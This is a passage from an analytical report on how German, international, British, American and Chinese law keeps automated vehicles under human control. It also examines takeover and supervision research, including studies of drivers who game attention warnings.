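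Santoni de Sio and Fossa distinguish three kinds of autonomy in the European report: making driving decisions, being free to get about, and having a public say in transport. The German commission wrote most about the first. It welcomed greater mobility for people who cannot drive, but mainly as a benefit of the technology, and did not weigh it against a driver's wish for control. On the public's say, rule 12 gives people a right to information about new technologies and calls for an independent body to review the guidance on programming cars. The commission also left the conflict between safety and freedom to democratic decision, so the two reports differ partly in emphasis. Still, the European report would probably offer more support to a blind person who needs a driverless car, and the German one to a motorist who wants to keep driving.

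### From ethical rules to the Road Traffic Act

Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the commission's report on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). German law already had rules for automated cars with a driver. An amendment dated four days earlier had added Level 3 cars to the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Under these rules, the driver must be able to override or switch off the system at any time, and the system must give the driver enough warning before it hands over control. Anyone who switches the system on remains the driver, even while not steering.

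The amendment thus covered much of what rules 16 and 17 demand. It also resolved the question about grabbing the wheel, at least at Level 3, in favour of the driver. But it legally obliges drivers to obey promptly when the system commands them to take over.

In August 2017 the German government welcomed the commission's report and published a plan of action. It said that nobody may be forced to use automated driving systems, and promised binding rules on how to program cars for unavoidable accidents.

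The next major change, the Act on Autonomous Driving, took effect on 28 July 2021, according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). It allows driverless vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved. The law's official explanation mentions shuttle buses and goods transport as examples, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

Each vehicle has a "technical supervision" in place of a driver, and this must be a natural person, not a company or a computer. Slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) list "no driver" and "no remote driving" among the starting points for the law, and describe technical supervision as in line with the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. The supervisor provides remote assistance, which means giving advice or authorisation from elsewhere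 without steering. The Bundesregierung's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* explains that only the vehicle's own functions steer it.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane, and a driverless shuttle could pass it only by crossing a solid line.

1. The shuttle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it brings itself to a minimal risk condition and turns on its hazard lights.
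2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
4. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it first and stop if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor and the passengers can each deactivate the vehicle at any time, and it then brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The shuttle can therefore pass the lorry only if a person approves and the safety check succeeds.

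This meets the override demand for stopping the vehicle, but nobody can take over the steering. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, so it may not be stopped if neither the supervisor nor a passenger notices a mistake. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle immediately when it signals that this is necessary, which means the person sometimes acts on the machine's instructions.

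Requiring the supervisor to be a natural person also helps meet the demand that somebody answer for the vehicle. The keeper, roughly the person or company that runs the vehicle, must make sure someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can obtain the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications.

Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, compare the arrangement to a remote control with a kill switch. "Kill switch" is a good description, but "remote control" suggests steering, which the supervisor does not do. Lütge had served on the ethics commission, and the article traces which of the commission's ideas made it into the law.

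The commission's demands survive most clearly in the law's accident-avoidance clause, which requires driverless vehicles to have a system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If danger to one life or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. But the clause does not mention the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the legislators meant to keep the ban, but they want public authorities to state this clearly instead of leaving companies to decide. They also point out that the law does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear, for example, whether a car may treat a pedestrian who is crossing illegally differently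 from one obeying the rules.

| The commission's rule | What the Road Traffic Act did with it |
|---|---|
| 6: no forced submission to automation | The government promised this in 2017, but the Act does not guarantee it |
| 7 and 9: priorities in unavoidable accidents | Human life comes first and personal characteristics do not count; there is nothing explicit on numbers |
| 8: no programmed substitute for a driver's moral judgement | Only partly adopted, since the vehicle must follow programmed priorities in an accident |
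| 13: limits on central control of traffic | No general limit, though vehicles must have protected radio links |
| 16: always clear who is driving | At Level 3 the user is the driver; a driverless vehicle has a supervisor |
| 17: no abrupt handover | A Level 3 system must warn the driver in good time |
| 19: a safe state without human help | Compulsory for driverless vehicles |

Supervisors do little to preserve the kind of human moral judgement that rule 8 describes. They consider a manoeuvre only after the vehicle has stopped or asked for help. Nobody could consult them in the fraction of a second before a collision, so the vehicle has to rely on its programmed priorities.

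### What practice has found

Engineers who have tried to get vehicles approved report that parts of the law are hard to apply. *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen anhand eines praktischen Beispiels* (Fischer, Hartmann and Bahn, 2025) describes the German Aerospace Center's experience with U-Shift, a driverless vehicle in development that can swap a passenger capsule for a freight capsule during operation. A combined trial in Braunschweig is due to start in 2027.

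Their most important finding for human authority is that the law does not make clear when the vehicle may rely on the supervisor's approval. If the vehicle has to check only that it can physically carry out the manoeuvre, it could follow a supervisor's mistake into a crash. If it has to judge again whether the manoeuvre is safe, the supervisor's approval counts for much less. The team recommends discussing examples from real projects and amending the 2022 ordinance that contains the detailed approval rules.

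The accident-avoidance clause is also hard to satisfy, because reliably telling people from objects still takes a lot of technical effort. Fischer and colleagues suggest that regulators accept speed-dependent approaches. The law also requires a vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio link, but sets no limit on how long it may drive on first. Fischer and colleagues favour an industry proposal for a graded response, with thresholds at 10 and 20 seconds.

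The override requirement causes a different problem during trials. To get a test permit, developers must ensure that somebody can override the system on the spot, but U-Shift's drive unit has no driver's seat. The team proposes adding a driver's station to one unit for testing. Some ordinary traffic duties also need a person on board, such as putting out a warning triangle after a breakdown.

There is still little evidence of how technical supervision works in everyday service. *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reported that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached German roads in significant numbers. Studies and industry bodies mostly attributed this to the lack of internationally harmonised rules. European type approval, which lets a maker sell a vehicle throughout the EU, covered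 only small series of up to 1,500 Level 4 vehicles.

Germany has since moved away from one starting point of the 2021 Act. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a 2025 ordinance allows a person outside the vehicle to drive it remotely. If a driverless car reaches the edge of its approved area, a remote driver could then take over and continue the trip.

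## Does the law still require a human who can control the vehicle?

Germany had to reconcile its driverless vehicles with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic contains nearly the same rule. Both also say that drivers must "at all times be able to control" their vehicles or guide their animals.

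The two conventions set common traffic rules so that people can drive across borders, and member states base their national laws on them. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (Smith, 2020) reports that together they bound 133 states by 2020. Of these, 52 had joined only the Geneva Convention, 34 only the Vienna Convention, and 47 both. Two-thirds of the Geneva Convention's members must actively accept an amendment for it to pass, and none has passed. Vienna amendments take effect unless enough members object. States could therefore rewrite the duty of control in the Vienna Convention but had to keep almost identical wording in the Geneva Convention.

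### Who counts as a driver

The Vienna Convention uses the word "driver" more than 140 times but defines it only as a person who drives. A French delegate complained in 1949 that such a definition defined nothing. *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law* (Vellinga, 2019) examines how national courts have decided who counts as a driver. In the Netherlands, a passenger who pulls the handbrake is the driver at that moment, and so is somebody who walks beside a car and steers it through the open window. Germany's Federal Court of Justice counts as a driver anyone who sets the vehicle moving, keeps it moving or is busy operating it.

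In all these cases the driver works at least some of the controls and changes the car's speed or direction on the spot. Vellinga concludes that a vehicle at Level 4 or 5 has no driver in the conventions' sense. Neither the manufacturer nor the software can be the driver, because the conventions require drivers to hold a permit and be physically and mentally fit, which makes sense only for human beings.

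The control rule requires drivers to be *able* to control the vehicle, and Vellinga accepts that this may not mean exercising control all the time. A driver using cruise control, for example, can still brake. But somebody with that ability has to be there, so an empty taxi does not satisfy the rule.

### An override, or a technical standard

Driver assistance systems raised the first doubts about the rule. *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes a debate about whether modern assistance systems were compatible with the duty of control. OICA, the carmakers' international association, and several governments proposed wording to settle the question.

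The resulting amendment, Article 8(5bis), took effect in March 2016. It treats a system that influences how a vehicle drives as compatible with the driver's duty in either of two cases:

- the system meets international technical rules on how manufacturers build and fit it and how people use it; or
- the driver can override it or switch it off.

This amendment allows automation that either meets the technical rules or lets the driver override it. A system that meets the rules therefore satisfies the treaty even if the driver cannot override it, though people often describe the amendment as requiring an override. The strength of the override depends on what vehicle regulators put in those rules. They have kept it fairly strong for driver assistance. The UN regulation on Level 2 systems (available on EUR-Lex) forbids support that would harm the driver's control over how the vehicle behaves.

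The 2016 amendment left the driver in place, so it could not help a vehicle that had none.

### Three readings of the driver rule

The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that oversees both conventions, spent years on that problem. Smith describes three interpretations its members proposed.

- **Operating the controls:** Only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver. Some automated vehicles therefore lack one and break the rule.
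- **Giving directions:** A human who can name a destination or tell the vehicle to stop is also a driver, so every automated vehicle can have one.
- **Outside the treaty:** The conventions did not contemplate automated driving, so their driver rule does not apply to it.

Smith suggests the narrow reading appeals more to civil-law countries that have written the Vienna Convention into their own traffic codes, while common-law countries that belong to the Geneva Convention tend to prefer the other two readings. States also had practical motives, since some feared the treaties would hold back the technology and others feared companies would deploy it anyway and make the treaties look irrelevant. Smith observes that people become more interested in an interpretation when the solution it would justify seems achievable.

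The narrow reading best fits the ordinary meaning of "driver", and the court decisions that Vellinga collected support it. If giving directions were enough, a taxi passenger would be driving the taxi. The passenger of a driverless car would also need a driving permit and a fit body and mind, which would exclude many of the people such cars could help most. Still, the broader reading preserves two of the demands in the subordination principle, since somebody would have to set the vehicle's purpose and be able to stop it. Treating automated driving as outside the treaty preserves neither, because it would end the duty of human control in the vehicles where people are most likely to lose control.

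Smith also raises the possibility that the companies behind automated vehicles are their drivers. These companies supervise the systems, update the software and maintain the data long after the sale, so they are partly designers and partly operators. The conventions' present wording does not fit this idea, as Vellinga's objection about permits and fitness shows. But her preferred reform would move the law in a similar direction by borrowing *functioneel daderschap*, a Dutch doctrine that lets the law treat somebody as having committed an act they did not physically perform.

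### What "deemed" does

Eight governments, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed the solution that the Vienna Convention's members accepted. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) sets out and explains the text of Article 34bis. The requirement to have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while an automated driving system is driving, provided that the system complies with domestic technical regulation, any applicable international vehicle rules, and domestic law on operating the vehicle. The article has effect only in the territory of the state whose domestic rules the system must meet.

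The British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* explains that the amendment needed no express approval and would pass unless a third of the members rejected it or asked for a conference within twelve months. The amendment took effect on 14 July 2022.

To deem something is to treat it as true for legal purposes, whether or not it is. A contract might deem a letter delivered two days after posting, and the sender could then rely on that date even if the letter never arrived. Article 34bis works in the same way, without saying that the automated driving system or the passenger is a driver. The convention's amended definitions, reproduced on Overheid.nl, still describe a driver as a person.

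The amendment's supporters disagreed about whether it changed anything. According to the UNECE explanation, the approach respects the convention's substantive requirements. The Department for Transport called the amendment "merely clarificatory" because, in its view, both conventions already left room for automated vehicles. Other states thought they were creating an exemption. Smith, who supports the compromise, calls its ambiguity deliberate. If everybody had agreed that the Vienna Convention prohibited driverless vehicles until 2022, the same words in the Geneva Convention, which nobody expects to amend, would presumably still prohibit them.

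This was clever diplomacy, but it seems to keep the wording of human control while giving up most of the substance. The duty to be able to control the vehicle falls on "every driver", so when a vehicle counts as compliant without a driver, nobody on board or elsewhere has that duty. The treaty does not require anyone else to be able to stop the vehicle, and it makes nobody answerable for it.

The best defence of Article 34bis is that it lets states assign the driver's duties in whatever way suits their own law, as the Department for Transport emphasised. States can also refuse to admit automated vehicles, even if their neighbours admit them. This is real human authority, but governments exercise it over types of vehicle, before any journey begins. Nor does the treaty require them to exercise it well, since a country with lax domestic rules can comply with Article 34bis as fully as a strict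 one.

The human role of setting the vehicle's purposes survives better, mainly because the amendment does not change it. The convention now defines an automated driving system as handling manoeuvres and the controls, which does not include choosing where to go.

### The UN vehicle rules of June 2026

Article 34bis relies on technical rules. On 24 June 2026, a different UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted two sets of such rules for automated driving systems. They have the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

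Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national law. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It will bind the countries that apply it, but it is not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

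The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to fit automated vehicles, including vehicles with no driver controls, which is perhaps the clearest sign of how far the law has moved.

The new rules distinguish two kinds of automated feature, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. One kind, which corresponds roughly to Level 3, needs a "fallback user", a person who must take over when the system prompts them. The system must check that this person is ready before handing over control. The other kind needs no fallback user, and the vehicle may be empty.

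If the fallback user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN term for what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules while doing so, whether or not it has a fallback user. So the system must be able to stop the vehicle without human help, even with a licensed driver in the front seat.

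The rules are least settled on **override**. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, cites disabling the manual controls while the system is driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. The 2016 amendment had offered letting drivers take control at any moment as one way to satisfy the treaty, but manufacturers may now need to guard against drivers doing so.

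In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked for clearer wording on handovers. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises their requests. They were worried that people might misread the present text as obliging a car that needs no fallback user to begin handing over whenever somebody on board asks. Suppose a woman travelling in such a car on the motorway decides that she would rather drive. Under the proposals:

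1. The car begins the handover only if it judges that she is available to drive.
2. It signals that the handover has started and suspends any film or game that it was showing her.
3. It reduces its own steering and braking gradually as she takes over, and may increase them again if the vehicle starts to respond unsafely.
4. If she is not properly engaged when the available time runs out, it must end the handover. Since she made the request, it may simply carry on driving instead of stopping, but it must promptly tell her why.

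Under the proposals, a passenger can ask for control, but the car decides whether she is fit to have it. There is a good case for this on a motorway, where a half-asleep passenger who grabs the wheel may hurt other people. But it reverses the relationship the older law assumed. The proposals also say little about whether she can make the car stop if it does not let her drive. Being able to stop the car seems more important for human authority than being able to steer it.

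The UN text also provides for remote intervention by a person, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes as help with manoeuvres while the automated system continues to perform the whole driving task. The United Kingdom has suggested that new requirements may be needed for what a vehicle does when expected remote support fails to arrive. It also wants an agreed definition of remote termination, which would disable the automated feature until somebody lifts the order.

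Manufacturers must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. They do so mainly through a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, along with a safety management system and continued monitoring on the road. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely on these more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

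The law still uses the careful human driver as a standard of comparison, even when no human has to be in the car. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, welcomed much of the draft but thought that comparison with a hypothetical driver needed objective criteria for measuring equivalence. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" where no independent body checks them. The second objection is serious for the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has less force in countries that apply Regulation No. 185, because an approval authority must review the safety case before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle.

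The drafting group has until January 2029 to propose amendments, and its first meeting in this new phase begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. The rules on override could therefore change before many vehicles depend on them.

### The United Kingdom names a user and an operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, assigns the driver's old duties more fully than the treaties do. It starts with a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself. The manufacturer or developer must intend a feature to let the vehicle travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

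A vehicle passes the British test only if it is safe when nobody is watching, which reverses the conventions' older rule that somebody must be able to control it at all times. The definition also excludes driver assistance, so a car that needs a human to watch for its mistakes is not legally self-driving, even if it is marketed that way.

Ministers must write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act distinguishes journeys with a user-in-charge from journeys without one.

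A *user-in-charge* sits in the vehicle, in a position to control it, while the automated feature drives. They are generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, for example if it runs a red light. They keep other duties, such as insuring the vehicle and staying sober enough to drive. If the vehicle issues a transition demand, a request to take over, they have a set period to respond. When that period ends, they become responsible for the driving, even if they have not taken over.

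The user-in-charge is probably the closest current equivalent of the driver in the conventions, because this person must be able to control the vehicle. The immunity makes the arrangement fairer than the usual Level 3 one, since nobody is held responsible for driving they were not doing. How fair it is in practice depends on whether people can regain their attention before the period ends.

For a journey with no user-in-charge, such as a ride in a driverless taxi, the vehicle needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. In Britain the operator can be a company, whereas a German technical supervisor must be a natural person. A British operator will no doubt employ people to watch its fleet, but the Act places the duty on the organisation. An organisation is more likely to be able to pay a fine, but this arrangement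 makes it harder to identify the individual who should have stopped the car.

Much of this still needs detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

### The United States regulates the equipment

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicle equipment, and the states mostly decide who may drive and who counts as the driver. The country is a party to the Geneva Convention but not the Vienna Convention, so Article 34bis does not apply to it.

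The federal standards never contained a general duty of human control, but regulators wrote many of them assuming that a person would sit behind a wheel. In the brake standard for cars, for example, they assumed a foot pedal. NHTSA has been gradually removing such assumptions. In 2022 it rewrote its crash-protection standards to cover vehicles with no manual controls. In August 2025 it granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, an exemption to demonstrate a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project that reviewed 81 standards to determine how each applies to unconventional designs, particularly those with automated driving systems.

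Tesla's Cybercab already carries passengers in Texas, so manual controls are no longer a practical requirement for putting a car on American roads. A maker must still meet the equipment standards or obtain an exemption.

In 2026 the US government did more to prepare rules on how automated systems should perform than to impose them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft global regulation in January. The United States voted for the regulation in June, but the vote did not make it American law. According to the notice, each party is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't. In July NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on remote assistance and driverless deployment. Comments close at the end of July 2027.

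Consumer Reports argued that filing a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from the equipment standards, and that exemptions should stay limited. This position makes sense if enforceable standards are the main way the public keeps authority over these vehicles. But it matters which standards remain, because a pedal doesn't protect anyone if nobody is there to press it. A standard that guaranteed passengers a way to stop the car would do more to preserve human authority than one that required a steering wheel.

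### China builds on the UN text

China has prepared a mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4. Its representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national regulation was based on the draft global text but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In June China voted for the finished global regulation and said it was willing to implement it.

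China will probably also require a person ready to take over at Level 3 and accept a vehicle without one at Level 4, even though the governments involved disagree about much else in technology policy. The additional Chinese provisions could still greatly affect what users are allowed to do, because the UN text does not fully settle the conditions for taking back control.

| Jurisdiction or rules (December 2026) | Which human must exist | What that human must be able to do |
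|---|---|---|
| Geneva Convention | A driver, though states dispute whether this covers automated vehicles | Control the vehicle at all times |
| Vienna Convention | A driver, unless a compliant automated system is driving | Control the vehicle at all times; no duty specified when the system is driving |
| UN rules of 2026 (Regulation No. 185 not yet in force) | A fallback user for some features; nobody on board for others | Take over when the system asks |
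| Germany | A driver at Level 3; a technical supervisor for driverless vehicles | Override or switch off at Level 3; approve manoeuvres and deactivate a driverless vehicle |
| United Kingdom (Act not yet fully in effect) | A user-in-charge, or a licensed operator that may be a company | Take over after a transition demand; the operator must detect and respond to problems |
| United States, federal rules | None specified; states set rules for drivers | No general federal requirement |
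| China, if its standard follows the UN model | A fallback user at Level 3; nobody on board at Level 4 | Take over when the system asks |

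## Can a supervising driver control an automated car?

Laws that still require a human in the driving seat depend on that person being able to control the car when necessary, whether they are supervising driver assistance or waiting for a takeover request from a Level 3 system. Human supervision is the most obvious way to keep an automated car subordinate to people, but it works only if people are good at supervising.

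### The ironies of automation

The classic argument against relying on a human supervisor is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers often consider human operators unreliable and want to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

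Taking over requires skills that fade without use, especially judging when and how hard to act. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator who once moved a process smoothly to a new level may keep overshooting like a novice. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A driver has less to catch up on, but one who has just looked up from a film doesn't know whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane.

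Monitoring fails because so little happens. According to vigilance experiments cited by Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as a car might by steering against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre.

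Bainbridge argued that a person monitoring an automated system may have an impossible task. If a computer is used because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, no person can check those decisions in real time. This is less true of present cars than of the industrial plants she discussed, since a driver needs no special calculation to see that the car is heading for a kerb. But as systems improve, drivers get less practice and have less reason to look. Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training people.

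Bainbridge's evidence about fading skill comes from plant operators, and drivers may not forget at the same rate. Someone who uses assistance only on motorways still practises on every other road. She also mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Nearly all of today's supervising drivers learned to drive unaided, so experiments on them reveal little about how someone who had hardly ever driven would cope.

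### What a takeover involves

Suppose a car is driving itself towards roadworks where the lane markings disappear, while the person in the driving seat reads messages on a phone. To take over, that person has to:

1. notice the alert, or the change in how the car is behaving;
2. understand the situation, including where the lane ends and what the surrounding traffic is doing;
3. decide whether to brake or change lanes;
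4. act, which means putting the phone down, reaching for the controls and using them; and
5. stabilise the car, so that it travels steadily at a safe speed in the right lane.

Most experiments stop timing at the fourth step. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. Takeover time does not account for whether the input is correct, so a driver who yanks the wheel the wrong way after one second is recorded as having taken over quickly.

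*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had little reason to hurry. To find out what lengthens a takeover, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

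| Difference between the conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Long warning instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds longer (few studies) |
| Doing a visual task hands-free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Any request to take over, instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
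| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds shorter (few studies) |
| Second takeover in the experiment, instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |

Age showed no consistent effect on how quickly drivers took over. The effect of practice suggests that experiments may overstate drivers' readiness, because a participant who has just taken over once will expect to do so again. Average times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers were, and times varied most in the conditions where the average was longest.

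Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. People may be quicker on the road: Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers across four manufacturers. But Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reviewed 51 studies and found that quicker takeovers were associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may not have caused all of this, since an emergency can make a driver react quickly and also make a crash more likely.

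### A hundred metres

At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres a second, so it travels about 100 metres during a three-second takeover. Whether that matters depends on how early the warning comes. Liang and colleagues report that researchers have most often tested warnings of about seven seconds, and the studies cited in their paper recommend 5 to 15 seconds.

| Warning before the hazard | Distance to the hazard at 120 km/h | Distance left after a three-second takeover |
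|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 167 metres | 67 metres |
| 7 seconds | 233 metres | 133 metres |
| 10 seconds | 333 metres | 233 metres |
| 15 seconds | 500 metres | 400 metres |

A car travelling at 120 km/h needs about 69 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared. If the driver is warned five seconds before the car would reach a stationary lorry and needs three seconds to take over, 67 metres are left for braking and the car hits the lorry at about 24 km/h. If holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the takeover, only 22 metres are left and the car hits the lorry at about 99 km/h. A seven-second warning would let the driver stop in both cases, provided they decide to brake hard straight away.

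Driver assistance may give no warning, because it can't warn about something it has not detected. Engineers call this a silent failure. The driver then has to notice the danger unaided and react before reaching it, and somebody looking at a phone may not notice it at all. The times in the table apply only when the system detects that the driver needs to take over.

### What drivers do while the car steers

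*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies of 1,482 people, about half of them on real roads, to compare Level 2 assistance with ordinary driving. Drivers looked away from the road more when the assistance was on, by about half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

The evidence about side tasks, such as texting, was weaker. Drivers did slightly more of them with assistance overall, but the increase came from three simulator samples, and the on-road samples showed no significant change. The pattern of results also suggested that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising drivers look away to relieve boredom, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that drivers' mental workload was about the same with and without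 assistance.

Studies of longer use had worse results. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, describes two studies, each a month long, that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with an assistance system called Pilot Assist. IIHS found that they were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something similar with the system on than when driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as they grew comfortable with the system, and others were distracted from the start. One of the three groups was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system.

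Volunteers who choose when to use assistance may switch it on when the road is easy or when they want to do something else, so the system may not have caused all of that distraction. The cause hardly matters for safety, because a driver looking at a phone supervises the car poorly.

### Do warnings bring attention back?

Many cars have driver monitoring, which checks whether the driver is paying attention and issues warnings if not. The other month-long study tested how people respond to these warnings. Fourteen drivers who had never used a system like Tesla's Autopilot drove a 2020 Model 3 equipped with it. Over more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, according to Electronics360, or roughly one every three miles. Malay Mail (2024) reported that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and that this mostly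 stopped the warnings from escalating.

The warnings were very effective at getting drivers to comply, but many drivers quickly learned the timing of the reminders and could do other things between them. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

Bainbridge described an older version of the problem, in which plant operators were commonly made to keep a log so that they would watch their instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a nudge of the wheel shows that the driver has a hand available, but it is little evidence that the driver has seen the brake lights ahead. To show that a warning restores attention, researchers would have to test whether drivers detect hazards better after receiving one.

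### Feeling safe at the wheel

Drivers who feel safe while supervising may have good or bad reasons for it. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, an earlier version of its present Level 2 system. The interviewers had recruited 103 people through social media and spoken to them by video call, and 99 of the interviews were usable. A program found passages in which people mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane close to words about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which theories of meaningful human control treat as part of tracking human reasons.

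All 37 remarks about feeling unsafe concerned times when the car had not done what the driver wanted, but so did 13 of the 54 remarks about feeling safe, including seven about braking. Some of these drivers felt safe because taking over seemed easy. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override sudden braking. Another, who had never felt unsafe, braked whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast.

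Others felt safe because they thought the car made better decisions than they did. One driver was unsure why the car had moved into a lane that did not look faster, but about ten seconds later that lane turned out to be faster. This had happened so often that the driver no longer thought it could be coincidence. That may have been a reasonable conclusion about choosing lanes, but it's a risky habit for a supervisor, because someone who has learned to read odd behaviour as better judgement will probably hesitate when the behaviour is a mistake.

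The counts are rough because the program counted "comfort" as a sign of both safety and trust, so these two measures overlap, and it missed anyone who made the same point in other words. The interviews record how people felt about taking over, not how well they did it. People who joined a test programme and volunteered to discuss it are probably keener on the technology than most drivers.

### Can better design keep drivers capable?

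Defenders of supervision can reply that these drivers had poor equipment, and that better monitoring, longer warnings and shared steering would keep them capable. Drivers who learn to nudge the wheel when a system monitors their steering could presumably learn to look at the road when a camera monitors them. This would at least address handheld phone use, which lengthens takeovers more than almost anything else researchers have measured. But a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, so a camera would solve only part of the problem Bainbridge described.

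Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when the warning gives them more time than they need to respond, but worse when it is unnecessarily long, partly because they may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The right length depends on the person and the speed. In one experiment, older people preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. Another study found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

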